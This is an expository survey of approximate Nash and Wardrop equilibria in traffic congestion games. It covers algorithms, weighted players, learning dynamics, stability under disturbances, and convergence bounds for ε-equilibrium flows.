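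Algorithms can do better if the latencies are polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2011) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for games that are not symmetric. For linear latencies, it finds a state in which each player's cost is at most about twice that of their best alternative. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, 2020) lowered this factor from 2 to 1.61 for linear latencies, from 6 to 3.35 for quadratic ones, from 20 to 8.60 for cubic ones, and from 111 to 27.46 for polynomials of degree four, in each case plus an arbitrarily small amount. These appear to be the best guarantees so far.

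Both algorithms sort players into blocks by cost and let the most expensive blocks settle first. Once those players are close to equilibrium among themselves, too little potential remains among the cheaper players for their moves to disturb the expensive ones much. A central planner has to decide who moves when, and in the 2020 version players respond to artificially modified latencies. The algorithms are therefore weak evidence that drivers left to themselves would get near equilibrium. The approximation factors are also large for a forecast. A common formula for road travel times has degree four, and for that degree the guarantee allows a driver's trip to take 27 times as long as necessary.

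Hard games may be rare, however. Giannakopoulos adds independent random noise to the latencies and proves that any sequence of moves that each improve the mover's cost by a factor of more than $1+\varepsilon$ then reaches an approximate equilibrium in an expected number of steps polynomial in the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. The game need not be symmetric. With $n$ players and $m$ resources whose latencies lie between $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$, the potential is at most $nm\,c_{\max}$, and each move lowers it by at least $c_{\min}\,\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The number of steps is therefore at most

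$$\Bigl(1+\frac1\varepsilon\Bigr)\,nm\,\frac{c_{\max}}{c_{\min}}.$$

This bound is large only if some latency is tiny, which noise makes unlikely. A bound ten times as large is about a tenth as likely, and the sequence can't be longer than the number of states, so the average stays polynomial. The bound grows as the noise shrinks. In the general version of the model, a road's latency with five cars is also independent of its latency with six. This is unrealistic, but Giannakopoulos proves similar results for polynomial latencies.

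### Players of different sizes

So far every player has added the same amount to the load. In a weighted congestion game, players have different weights (a haulage firm might send a whole fleet along one route), and a resource's latency depends on the total weight of the players using it. Such games may have no pure equilibrium.

This small example uses numbers fitted to a construction in *Existence and Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2020). A heavy player has weight 2 and a light player has weight 1. There are two gentle roads, $G_1$ and $G_2$, with latency $9x$ at load $x$, and two steep roads, $S_1$ and $S_2$, with latency $2x^2$. The heavy player uses either $G_1$ and $S_1$, or $G_2$ and $S_2$. The light player uses either $G_1$ and $S_2$, or $G_2$ and $S_1$. The players therefore always share exactly one road.

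| Shared road | Heavy player pays | Light player pays | Who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 18 + 18 = 36 | 9 + 18 = 27 | Heavy, to pay 35 |
| Gentle | 27 + 8 = 35 | 27 + 2 = 29 | Light, to pay 27 |

Whenever either player switches, the two go from sharing one kind of road to sharing the other. The heavy player prefers to share a gentle road and the light player a steep one, so one of them always wants to move, and they cycle through the four states forever. The cycle stops if the heavy player tolerates 36 instead of switching to get 35. Both states with a shared steep road are then multiplicative ε-equilibria with ε = 1/35, or about 3%.

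A tolerance this small isn't always enough. Christodoulou and colleagues give the thresholds below. A factor of 1.1 means that no player can reduce their cost by a factor of more than 1.1.

| Latencies | An equilibrium always exists at factor | Some games have none below factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with a constant term | 1 (exact) | – |
| Quadratic | 2 | 1.054 |
| Cubic | 3 | 1.107 |
| Degree 4 | 4 | 1.153 |
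| Any nondecreasing, $n$ players | $n$ | about $n/\ln n$ |

*On approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games with polynomial latencies* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2019) shows that, for polynomials of degree $d$, any sequence of moves that each improve the mover's cost by a factor of more than $d$ must end, so a $d$-approximate equilibrium always exists. For large $d$, some games have no approximate equilibrium with a factor below about $\sqrt d/(2\ln d)$, which is far less than $d$. For factors between these two bounds, nobody knows in general whether an approximate equilibrium always exists. Deciding whether a given game has an approximate equilibrium is NP-complete for any fixed factor at which a game without one can be constructed.

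In the worst known games of degree four, some player can always save about 13%, twice the average indifference band that Di and colleagues estimated in Minneapolis. In a static model, ordinary cars are too small and too similar to prevent a pure equilibrium, but games in which equal-sized packets queue on links can also lack one.

### Learning from experience

Commuters all choose their routes each morning rather than taking turns, and they know roughly how earlier days went. If everyone reacts at the same time, the potential may rise. For example, if two drivers on the same road both switch to an empty one, they will still be sharing a road.

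Blum and colleagues make only a weak assumption about how drivers learn. A driver's regret after $T$ days is the difference between their average travel time and that of the best single route in hindsight:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\;-\;\min_{P}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_P(f^t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the driver's travel time on day $t$ and $f^t$ is that day's flow. Many simple learning rules bring this regret to zero, including some that use only the times of the driver's own trips. Blum and colleagues prove that if all drivers in a nonatomic game use such rules, even different ones, then after enough days the flow is an average ε-equilibrium on all but a fraction ε of days. On the other days, the flow can be farther from equilibrium because many drivers happen to try a poor route at once.

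The guarantee can take a long time to apply because it requires regret of order $\varepsilon^4$. With standard rules, regret after $T$ days falls like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of days by 256. This is an upper bound, and real convergence may be much faster. The bound also gets worse as latency functions get steeper, which is unavoidable. Suppose one road takes no time until a third of the traffic is on it and an hour beyond that, while another does the same at two thirds. At the exact equilibrium, nobody loses any time. But drivers with almost no regret can still switch between the roads so that each is jammed on about half the days. Neither road is then better on average, yet at least a third of the traffic loses an hour every day.

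In multiplicative weights, one of the best-known learning rules, a player gives each strategy a probability, lowers it more when the strategy's cost is higher, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) compares two versions for atomic players. With learning rate $\eta$ and expected cost $c$, the linear version multiplies a probability by $1-\eta c$ and the exponential version by $(1-\eta)^c$. The two are almost the same when $\eta$ is small.

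When $\eta$ stays constant and large, the versions behave very differently. In the linear version, the expected potential falls at every step until the probabilities stop changing. This holds in every congestion game, for any learning rates that keep $1-\eta c$ positive. If the rule's fixed points are isolated and every strategy starts with positive probability, the players converge to an exact equilibrium, which may be mixed.

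The exponential version can fail to reach an equilibrium even with two players and two identical roads. Palaiopanos and colleagues set each road's cost to half its number of users and $\eta$ to $1-e^{-10}$. If both players start with the same probability of taking the first road, they almost always end up in a cycle in which that probability alternates between about 14% and 86%. In another two-road example, where one road is 1.4 times as costly as the other and $\eta$ is higher still, the behaviour is chaotic. There are cycles of every length, and from uncountably many starting points play never settles into any cycle.

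These rates are extreme, since one unit of cost divides a probability by about 22,000. But *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (2021) shows that any fixed rate leads to instability or chaos for nonatomic traffic on two roads once total demand is high enough. These results are consistent with Blum and colleagues, because multiplicative weights brings regret to zero only if the learning rate falls over time.

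### Exact equilibrium from imperfect choices

In the learning model with which Li and colleagues defend the Wardrop equilibrium, each route $k$ has a valuation $s_k$, where a lower number is better. Every day, travellers add the latest travel time, multiplied by a weight $w_t$, and then choose route $k$ with probability

$$p_k=\frac{e^{-r s_k}}{\sum_j e^{-r s_j}}.$$

The number $r$ determines how strongly players favour routes with better valuations. They keep trying worse routes unless those routes' valuations are infinitely worse.

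Earlier models of this kind averaged past travel times, whereas Li and colleagues add them up. At a Wardrop equilibrium, all used routes take equally long, so their average times become equal. If two thirds of travellers should take one route and one third another, equal averages can't explain the uneven split. Total times can, because differences that built up before equilibrium can remain permanently. If an unused route stays slower than the others, the gap between its total and theirs keeps growing, and the probability of choosing it goes to zero. A model based on averages keeps some traffic on every route.

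Li and colleagues illustrate this with three parallel roads whose latencies are $x$, $x+1$ and $x+2.25$, and three units of traffic. On the first day the travellers split equally among the roads, and the trips take 1, 2 and 3.25. With $r=0.25$ and $w_t=1$, the flow is almost exactly at equilibrium after 12 days, with two thirds of the travellers on the first road, one third on the second and nobody on the third. Trips on the first two roads then take the same time, but the total for the second is higher by $\ln 2/0.25\approx2.8$, which is why only half as many travellers use it.

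For general networks, they prove convergence from any starting point if the weights either shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, or stay constant at some $w<1/(2rL)$, where $L$ measures how strongly travel times respond to route choices. Shrinking weights need an infinite sum because travellers who stop learning too soon can get stuck far from equilibrium. The latency functions must also be smooth and nondecreasing, although a road's latency may depend to some extent on traffic elsewhere.

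With a constant weight, this is the same rule as exponential multiplicative weights. Both multiply the probability of a route by $e^{-\lambda c}$ and rescale, where $\lambda$ is $rw$ in one case and $-\ln(1-\eta)$ in the other. Two identical roads show why one paper finds convergence and the other finds cycles. Let each road take $A$ times the share of travellers on it, and let $x_t$ be the share on the first road on day $t$. Then

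$$\ln\frac{x_{t+1}}{1-x_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}-\lambda A\,(2x_t-1).$$

Close to the equal split, the deviation changes by a factor of $1-\lambda A/2$ each day. It shrinks if $\lambda A<4$. If $\lambda A>4$, travellers overshoot the equal split by more each day. In the cycling example of Palaiopanos and colleagues, $\lambda A$ is 5. More demand increases $A$, so a reaction that is mild enough on quiet roads can be too strong on busy ones.

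The exact equilibrium is therefore a reasonable prediction if drivers react cautiously, remember all their past trips and have enough time to adjust, although on any given day they are only near it. The theorem does not cover the choice of departure time, for which day-to-day adjustment can be unstable, and it assumes that the same travellers face the same roads every day.

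## What stability must an equilibrium have to predict behaviour under constant disturbance?

Rain, roadworks and minor accidents change travel times every day, and the number of people on the road varies too. An equilibrium for an average day is a useful forecast only if traffic stays near it despite these changes. The convergence result of Li and colleagues does not cover them.

### Three kinds of stability

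One kind of stability is recovery from a single shock. If an accident blocks a road for one morning, drivers take other routes and may go back to their old ones over the following days. Whether they do depends on how they adjust as well as on the equilibrium. With multiplicative weights on two identical roads, traffic near the equal split returns to it only if the step size, which sets how strongly drivers react, is below a limit. When the latency of each road is the $p$-th power of its load, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) gives this limit as $2^{p+1}/p$.

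*Stability analysis of transportation networks with multiscale driver decisions* (Como, Savla and colleagues, 2013) models networks with one origin and one destination. Drivers slowly revise their preferences among whole routes but react immediately to congestion at each junction, so a driver who meets an unexpected jam can take a detour without giving up the usual route. If preferences change slowly enough compared with the traffic, the flow ends up near the Wardrop equilibrium. Como and colleagues describe this as robustness to "non-persistent" perturbations.

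A forecast must also tolerate small errors in the game's data. A planner who measures demand or latencies slightly wrong computes the equilibrium of a slightly different game, so the forecast is useful only if the two equilibria are close. *Properties of the Equilibrium State in Transportation Networks* proves that, under fairly weak conditions, equilibrium travel times are continuous functions of demand, though these functions can have kinks. On Pigou's two roads, a trip takes $r$ hours when demand $r$ is at most 1. Any further traffic takes the constant road, so the travel time stays at one hour.

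Continuity alone gives little information about how far the equilibrium moves. In the earlier example, each of the two 30-minute roads slows down by $a$ minutes when it carries all the traffic. If roadworks add $\delta$ minutes to the first road, its equilibrium share of the traffic falls from $1/2$ to $1/2-\delta/(2a)$, as long as that is not negative. A 30-second delay reduces the share to 48.75% when $a=20$, but to 25% when $a=1$.

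Forecasting requires stability under ongoing perturbations, where traffic stays close to the equilibrium indefinitely while small disturbances keep arriving. Traffic may not have time to recover from one disturbance before the next. Drivers' imprecise choices are also a disturbance, since at any moment some drivers may be on routes slightly slower than the fastest. Olver and colleagues had already shown that equilibria in their queueing model stay close to the original after a limited number of small shocks. They call this a "much weaker" property than the one they needed to prove convergence.

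In a static game, ongoing perturbations can be equivalent to changed data. If traffic settles at the equilibrium for each day's conditions, yesterday's error has no effect today. But when queues or habits carry over, errors can build up.

### From perturbed costs to ε-equilibria

Suppose disturbances change the travel time of every route by at most δ. Write $\tilde\ell_P$ for the disturbed travel time of route $P$, and let $f$ be an exact equilibrium under the disturbed times. If $P$ carries traffic and $Q$ is any other route of the same commodity, then

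$$\ell_P(f)\le\tilde\ell_P(f)+\delta\le\tilde\ell_Q(f)+\delta\le\ell_Q(f)+2\delta.$$

So $f$ is an additive 2δ-equilibrium of the original game. For instance, if the weather changes each route's travel time by at most two minutes, no driver at that day's equilibrium is on a route that would be more than four minutes slower than the best alternative on an average day. The factor of 2 is necessary because the weather may make the driver's route two minutes faster and the alternative two minutes slower.

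The calculation does not depend on what causes the disturbance, so a theorem about all additive ε-equilibria covers measurement errors, bad weather and small unmodelled tolls, as long as together they change any route's cost by at most ε/2. It does not cover changes in demand, because these alter the set of possible flows.

Every additive 2δ-equilibrium $f$ is also an exact equilibrium of some game with route times shifted by at most δ. Let $m_i$ be the time of the fastest route for commodity $i$ under $f$. The shift is $m_i+\delta-\ell_P(f)$ for each route $P$ in use and δ for each unused route. Routes in use take between $m_i$ and $m_i+2\delta$, so every shift is between −δ and δ. After the shifts, every route in use takes $m_i+\delta$ and no unused route is faster. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) proves this equivalence for two-player games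 with payoffs given by tables.

Allowing every ε-equilibrium is thus the same as allowing every shift of route times by up to ε/2. But some of these shifts may be unrealistic, because the construction corrects each route separately, and there may be no change to the latencies of individual roads that produces the same corrections.

The equivalence fails for the average rule. If one road always takes 30 minutes and another always takes 40, changing each travel time by at most half a minute still leaves everyone on the first road. But with ε = 1 minute, the average rule allows 10% of drivers to use the second road, because their ten-minute losses average to one minute across all drivers. Balcan and Braverman give a similar example with two players.

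In games with several stages, the time at which the loss is measured also matters. Radner's firms compare average profits over the whole game, so a large loss in the last period hardly counts. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) instead requires every action to be within ε of the best one when the player takes it. An equilibrium of a game with nearly the same payoffs satisfies this stricter rule in the original game if the players' plans are optimal after every possible history. The converse holds for equilibria in which nobody randomises.

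### The limit as ε goes to zero

In static nonatomic games, limits of ε-equilibria are exact equilibria. Suppose the margins $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$ shrink to zero and each flow $f^n$ is an additive $\varepsilon_n$-equilibrium. Because there are finitely many routes and demand is fixed, the set of possible flows is closed and bounded, and therefore compact. Some subsequence of the flows $f^n$ therefore converges to a possible flow $f$.

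Suppose route $P$ carries traffic under $f$. It then also carries traffic under $f^n$ for all large $n$ in the subsequence, so

$$\ell_P(f^n)\le\ell_Q(f^n)+\varepsilon_n$$

for every alternative $Q$. Since latencies are continuous, letting $n$ grow gives $\ell_P(f)\le\ell_Q(f)$, and $f$ is an exact equilibrium.

If the exact equilibrium is unique, the whole sequence converges to it. Otherwise some subsequence would stay at least a fixed distance from it, yet by the same argument part of that subsequence would converge to an exact equilibrium, which could only be the unique one. When there are several exact equilibria, the distance from the $\varepsilon_n$-equilibria to the nearest exact equilibrium still goes to zero. The argument also works for the average rule, because total excess travel time is continuous in the flow.

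Travel times must be continuous in traffic to guarantee that a limit of equilibria is itself an equilibrium. Suppose one road always takes 30 minutes, while another takes 30 minutes when it carries less than half the traffic and 40 minutes otherwise. Every split with less than half the traffic on the second road is an exact equilibrium. These splits can approach an equal split, at which the second road takes ten minutes longer than the first.

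The compactness argument gives no rate of convergence. Suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes $1+z^4$ hours when a share $z$ of the traffic uses it. At the exact equilibrium everyone takes the first road, but the additive rule allows $z$ to be as large as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. A tolerance of 0.0001 hours, about a third of a second, lets a tenth of the traffic use the second road. Higher powers of $z$ make convergence even slower.

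The argument also gives no way to choose among several exact equilibria. Each one is an ε-equilibrium for every ε, so different sequences can converge to different exact equilibria, and a single sequence can keep jumping between them.

### Which equilibria survive a perturbation?

The compactness argument shows that equilibria of slightly changed games lie near equilibria of the original, but not that every original equilibrium has an exact equilibrium of the changed game near it. For example, if two roads both always take 30 minutes, every split of the traffic is an exact equilibrium. Once roadworks add one second to the first road's travel time, the only exact equilibrium is for everyone to take the other road.

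Game theorists call an equilibrium essential if every sufficiently similar game has an exact equilibrium close to it. Wu and Jiang introduced the idea in 1962 for games with finitely many players and strategies, and *Essential equilibria of n-person noncooperative games* (2000) continues their work. No split between the two constant roads is essential, because a tiny extra delay on either road moves everyone to the other.

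Such cases are exceptional in some classes of game. *Essential Stationary Equilibria of Mean Field Games* (2020) studies games with a continuum of players who move among finitely many states. It proves that a unique equilibrium is always essential, and that a game whose equilibria are all essential exists arbitrarily close to any game in the class.

Balcan and Braverman call a game (δ, Δ)-perturbation stable if, whenever every payoff changes by at most δ, every equilibrium of the changed game lies within distance Δ of some equilibrium of the original. The distance between two equilibria is the amount of probability a player must move between strategies to get from one to the other, using the larger of the two players' amounts. Balcan and Braverman argue that without this property, we may learn little about the game people really play from an equilibrium computed with estimated payoffs. In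 stable games with not too many equilibria, they can also find approximate equilibria faster than the general method they compare with, even from slightly wrong payoffs.

A stable game may have very different equilibria. In one of Balcan and Braverman's examples, two people each decide whether to stay at home or go to one of several meeting places. Staying at home is worth 1/2, and going out is worth 1 if they meet and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, they may both stay at home, both go to the same place, or randomise. If payoffs change by at most δ, with δ below 1/12, every equilibrium of the changed game is within 4δ of an original one, but this does not tell a forecaster where the two people will meet.

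The two constant roads also satisfy the routing version of this definition, even with Δ = 0, because every split is an equilibrium before the roadworks. But none of those equilibria is essential. A forecaster relying on one particular equilibrium needs to know that the equilibria of similar games are close to it, and stability guarantees this only if the original equilibria are close together.

Allowing inexact choices in the changed game removes the asymmetry. If every route time changes by at most δ, no driver at an exact equilibrium of the original game can save more than 2δ by switching, so that equilibrium is a 2δ-equilibrium of the changed game. Drivers who ignore a one-second delay can keep any split between the two constant roads.

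Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, prove a much more general result for Bayesian games, where players may have private information. For any equilibrium of a game and any sequence of games that approach that game, the games in the sequence have ε-equilibria that converge to that equilibrium, with ε going to zero. The basic version averages a player's loss before they receive their private information, so players can choose badly after receiving rare information, as *Can we use epsilon equilibrium as a refinement tool?* explains. Under stronger conditions on beliefs, nearly every type of player is close to a best reply even after learning their information.

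A common way to choose among equilibria is to perturb the game slightly and discard those that disappear. Jackson and colleagues undermine this method by showing that a discarded equilibrium can reappear if players accept nearly best replies. A specific model of random choice can still favour one equilibrium over another, especially when players are large, but small errors alone do not.

### Drift and self-correction

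How much ongoing disturbances matter depends on whether the system corrects its errors. Let $x(t)$ be the number of vehicles by which a queue exceeds its equilibrium length. It starts at zero, and disturbances $u(t)$ add or remove vehicles at a rate of at most δ. If nothing corrects the error, then

$$\dot x=u(t),\qquad |x(t)|\le\delta t,$$

and a constant disturbance of size δ reaches this bound. Now suppose the excess also shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, with restoring force $k>0$:

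$$\dot x=-kx+u(t),\qquad |x(t)|\le\int_0^t e^{-k(t-s)}\delta\,ds=\frac{\delta}{k}\bigl(1-e^{-kt}\bigr)\le\frac{\delta}{k}.$$

A disturbance of one vehicle a minute can produce an error of 180 vehicles over a three-hour rush hour if there is no restoring force, but one of 0.1 per minute keeps the error from ever exceeding ten vehicles.

Over a fixed period $T$, neither error can exceed $\delta T$, so both go to zero as δ does. Proving convergence for each fixed period is therefore not enough to distinguish the two systems. Over an unlimited period, the drifting error can grow without bound for any positive δ, while the self-correcting one stays within $\delta/k$.

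The drifting system also stays close after any fixed number of small shocks. A shock of five extra vehicles leaves an error of five, and three such shocks leave an error of at most fifteen. Olver and colleagues had to rule out this kind of accumulation. Their convergence theorem for queues relies on a tendency to "revert to the mean". Later perturbations may push an overlong queue back towards its equilibrium length, but must not keep making it longer.

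Even a system that recovers completely from every single shock can drift if its restoring force weakens over time. Take

$$\dot x=-\frac{x}{1+t}+u(t).$$

After a single shock, the error shrinks to zero. Under a constant disturbance δ, it is $\frac{\delta}{2}\bigl(1+t-\frac{1}{1+t}\bigr)$, which grows without bound.

For drivers who learn from day to day, the restoring force depends on how strongly they react. With two identical roads and the learning rule of Li and colleagues, a small deviation from the equal split changes by a factor of $q=1-\lambda A/2$ each day. If new disturbances shift the split by up to δ a day, the total deviation stays within about $\delta/(1-|q|)$, as long as it remains small. It can reach about 2δ when $\lambda A=1$ and 20δ when $\lambda A=3.9$, even though traffic recovers from any single small shock in both cases.

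Random disturbances that are independent and average zero partly cancel, so without a restoring force the typical error grows like $\sqrt t$ instead of $t$, but it still grows without bound.

### Random delays in a network

Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009), in *Balancing Traffic in Networks*, studied nonatomic traffic in networks whose delays fluctuate randomly all the time. Their drivers learn by the replicator dynamics, a rule from evolutionary biology. If $x_P$ is the traffic on route $P$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average travel time of the commodity, then without noise

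$$\dot x_P=\lambda\,x_P\,\bigl(\bar\ell-\ell_P\bigr).$$

Traffic on a route grows when the route is faster than average, and the learning rate λ sets how quickly it grows. From almost every starting point, the flow converges to a Wardrop equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas then add independent random fluctuations to the delay on each link, so routes that share a link also share its fluctuations.

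The effect of the noise depends on whether the equilibrium is strict, meaning that each commodity uses a single route and every alternative is strictly slower. If traffic starts close enough to a strict equilibrium, it stays near it and converges to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, however strong the noise. The noise moves little traffic to or from a nearly empty route, so its effect fades as the slower routes empty.

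When the flow starts farther from equilibrium, convergence also depends on the learning rate. Let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the noise over all links and $\Delta\omega$ the average gap between a commodity's equilibrium route and its best alternative. If all drivers learn at the same rate $\lambda$ and $\lambda\sigma^2<\Delta\omega$, the flow converges to the strict equilibrium with probability 1 from any start at which the equilibrium routes carry some traffic. Slow learning helps because drivers then average out the noise instead of reacting to random delays as if they were lasting.

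*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) finds a similar result for games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and use a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. An equilibrium that stays exactly in place under every small change to the game is also stable when players learn under persistent uncertainty. An equilibrium without this property is not guaranteed to be stable. A strict routing equilibrium has a similar property, since no disturbance smaller than half the gap to the next-best route can make anyone switch.

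Most road networks have no strict equilibrium, because congestion spreads drivers over several routes. When every route carries traffic at equilibrium, the noise never fades, and it moves the flow away even if the flow starts exactly there. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas prove that the flow still spends most of its time near the equilibrium if learning is slow and the network is irreducible, meaning that drivers cannot change routes without changing the load on some link.

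Their bound measures distance by $\Theta$, which is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 where some route is empty. The long-run average of $\Theta^2$ is at most

$$\theta_\lambda^2=\frac14\left(\frac{\lambda_0}{\lambda}-1\right)^{-1},\qquad \lambda_0=\frac{m\rho\kappa^2}{\sigma^2},$$

provided that $\lambda<\frac45\lambda_0$. Here $m$ is the smallest slope of any latency function, ρ is total demand, and κ measures how independent the routes are. With a learning rate of $\lambda_0/26$, $\theta_\lambda$ is 0.1, and the flow spends at least 89% of its time within $\Theta=0.3$. Steeper latencies tighten the bound because they increase the penalty for crowding onto one road, so they act as a restoring force. Slower learning tightens it too, but the time needed to get near the equilibrium grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$.

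The bound holds most of the time, but not at every moment. This kind of noise has no maximum size, and it eventually pushes the flow arbitrarily close to every split in which all routes carry traffic, including splits far from equilibrium. For networks that are not irreducible, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas conjecture that the flow concentrates around the whole set of equilibria.

But random delays need not make the total flow fluctuate. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), individual travellers learn about random delays while the total flow stays in a steady state. As travellers become more patient and longer-lived, their average regret goes to zero and the steady flow approaches the Wardrop equilibrium. When average delays are linear functions of traffic plus a constant, fixed tolls that make the Wardrop equilibrium efficient also make the steady flow efficient in this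 limit.

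## Do epsilon-equilibrium flows approach the exact flow in static networks?

In a static network, ε-equilibria get arbitrarily close to the set of exact equilibria as ε goes to zero. The compactness argument that proves this doesn't show how fast they converge. A planner who thinks drivers will tolerate losing a minute also needs to know how wrong the forecast can be. That depends on how steeply travel times rise with traffic, and on whether the planner is forecasting travel times, the traffic on each road, or the routes people take.

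### What an exact equilibrium determines

A resource's latency is the same at every exact equilibrium. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026) give a short proof in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*. Suppose two equilibria put loads $x_e$ and $y_e$ on resource $e$. Both minimise Beckmann's potential, and because the potential is convex, it has the same value at every flow between them. Each resource's term in the potential is therefore linear between $x_e$ and $y_e$. Its slope is the latency, so the latency is constant between the two loads.

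A strictly increasing latency can't be constant between two different loads. If all latencies strictly increase, the loads are therefore unique as well.

Route flows often aren't unique, even then. Suppose drivers cross a river by one of two identical bridges and then a ridge by one of two identical tunnels, and all four get slower with traffic. At equilibrium, half the drivers use each bridge and half use each tunnel. But the share who take the north bridge and then the north tunnel can be anything from zero to one half, as long as the flows on the other three routes keep each bridge and tunnel at half. *Differences among route flow solutions for the user-equilibrium traffic assignment problem* compares 1,000 equilibrium route flows in a model of the Chicago region, all with the same load on every link.

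Route flows can also change completely when the game barely changes. *Sensitivity of Wardrop Equilibria*, by Englert, Franke and Olbrich, shows that in networks with one commodity and one unit of traffic, adding a tiny amount ε of demand can force every driver onto a different route, even when latencies are linear. The load on each road still changes by at most ε.

We can therefore ask whether latencies and loads converge to their exact values, but for route flows we can only ask how far an ε-equilibrium is from the nearest exact equilibrium.

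### The basic inequality

Let $f$ be an exact equilibrium with loads $x_e$, and let $f'$ be an additive ε-equilibrium with loads $x'_e$. Let $r$ be the total demand.

First fix all latencies at their values under $f'$. The drivers in $f'$ are then within ε of their fastest routes, and rearranging them as in $f$ can't give anyone a trip faster than the fastest route. The rearrangement saves at most $\varepsilon r$ in total:

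$$\sum_e (x'_e-x_e)\,\ell_e(x'_e)\ \le\ \varepsilon r.$$

Now fix the latencies at their values under $f$ instead. Everyone in $f$ is on a fastest route, so rearranging them as in $f'$ saves nothing:

$$\sum_e (x'_e-x_e)\,\ell_e(x_e)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

$$\sum_e (x'_e-x_e)\bigl(\ell_e(x'_e)-\ell_e(x_e)\bigr)\ \le\ \varepsilon r.$$

Every term on the left is nonnegative, because more load never makes a resource faster. Errors on different resources therefore can't cancel, and each term is at most $\varepsilon r$.

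The other two definitions of ε change only the right-hand side. For the average rule, where ε bounds the total time lost, Wu and Möhring get ε. For the multiplicative rule, Cheng and Jiang get ε times the total travel time the exact flow would have at the latencies of the ε-equilibrium.

A bound on latencies follows at once. Suppose one more unit of traffic never adds more than $M$ to a road's latency. Then the square of the latency error is at most $M$ times that road's term in the sum, so

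$$|\ell_e(x'_e)-\ell_e(x_e)|\ \le\ \sqrt{M\varepsilon r}.$$

This holds even when the loads aren't unique. Wu and Möhring prove the corresponding bound for the average rule and show that Pigou's two-road network attains it.

### Loads on roads that slow down with traffic

To bound the loads, we need latencies that rise at some minimum rate. If every latency function has slope at least $c>0$, each term of the basic inequality is at least $c(x'_e-x_e)^2$, and therefore

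$$\|x'-x\|\ =\ \Bigl(\sum_e(x'_e-x_e)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon r}{c}}.$$

Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) derived this estimate in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* to compare games with many small players to nonatomic games. It holds for any number of roads and commodities.

The bound can be much larger than the actual distance from the exact equilibrium. On the earlier pair of 30-minute roads that slow down by 20 minutes under full load, an ε of one minute lets each road's share differ from one half by at most 2.5 percentage points. The distance is therefore at most 0.035, while the bound is $\sqrt{1/20}\approx0.22$.

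Yet no smaller bound holds for all networks. We can show this by modifying an example by Cheng and Jiang, who connect $h$ copies of Pigou's network in a chain. In our version, each copy has an upper road with latency $x$ and a lower road with latency $1+x$, and one unit of traffic travels through the chain. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the upper road in every copy, and both roads have latency 1.

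Now divide the drivers into $h$ equal groups, and let each group take the lower road in a different copy and the upper road everywhere else. Upper roads then have latency $1-1/h$ and lower roads $1+1/h$. Each driver takes one lower road and so loses $2/h$, which makes this an ε-equilibrium with $\varepsilon=2/h$. The load on each of the $2h$ roads is off by $1/h$, so

$$\|x'-x\|=\sqrt{2h\cdot\frac1{h^2}}=\sqrt{\frac2h}=\sqrt\varepsilon,$$

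which is exactly the bound for $c=r=1$. With 100 copies, the distance is 0.14, although the load on each road is off by only 1% of the traffic. The distance is large because there are many small errors.

### A faster rate on a fixed network

The chain has to get longer as ε shrinks. If the network stays fixed, the error is at most proportional to ε.

The first step is to improve the right-hand side of the basic inequality. Let $g$ be an exact equilibrium route flow, chosen so that as little traffic as possible has to change routes to get from $f'$ to $g$, and call that amount $T$. Let $m'_i$ be the time of the fastest route for commodity $i$ under $f'$. Both flows carry the same demand, so subtracting $m'_i$ from every route's latency doesn't affect the sum:

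$$\sum_e (x'_e-x_e)\,\ell_e(x'_e)=\sum_i\sum_{P\in\mathcal P_i}(f'_P-g_P)\bigl(\ell_P(f')-m'_i\bigr)\ \le\ \varepsilon T.$$

If a route carries more traffic in $f'$ than in $g$, then $f'$ uses it, so it is at most ε slower than the fastest route. If it carries less, its term is zero or negative. The routes with extra traffic carry $T$ more in total, so the sum is at most $\varepsilon T$ rather than $\varepsilon r$, because drivers whose routes are the same in both flows no longer contribute to the bound.

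It remains to bound $T$ by the change in loads. The exact route flows are the solutions of a system of linear conditions: route flows are nonnegative, they meet the demand, and they produce the loads $x$. The flow $f'$ satisfies all of these except the last, which it misses by $x'-x$. A theorem that Alan Hoffman proved in 1952 bounds the distance from a point to the solutions of such a system by a constant times the amount by which the point violates it. So $T\le K\|x'-x\|$ for some $K$ that depends only on which resources each route uses. Combining this with the minimum slope gives

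$$c\,\|x'-x\|^2\le\varepsilon T\le\varepsilon K\,\|x'-x\|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\frac{K\varepsilon}{c}\quad\text{and}\quad T\le\frac{K^2\varepsilon}{c}.$$

The bound on $T$ means that route flows also converge to the set of exact equilibria, though not necessarily to a particular one. The share of drivers who would have to change routes to reach some exact equilibrium shrinks in proportion to ε.

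On two parallel roads, $K=1/\sqrt2$. With $c=20$ and ε equal to one minute, the bound is 0.035, which equals the true maximum. In the chain, every driver has to change routes, so $T=1$, but the loads change by only $\sqrt{2/h}$. Therefore $K$ is at least $\sqrt{h/2}$, and it grows as the chain gets longer.

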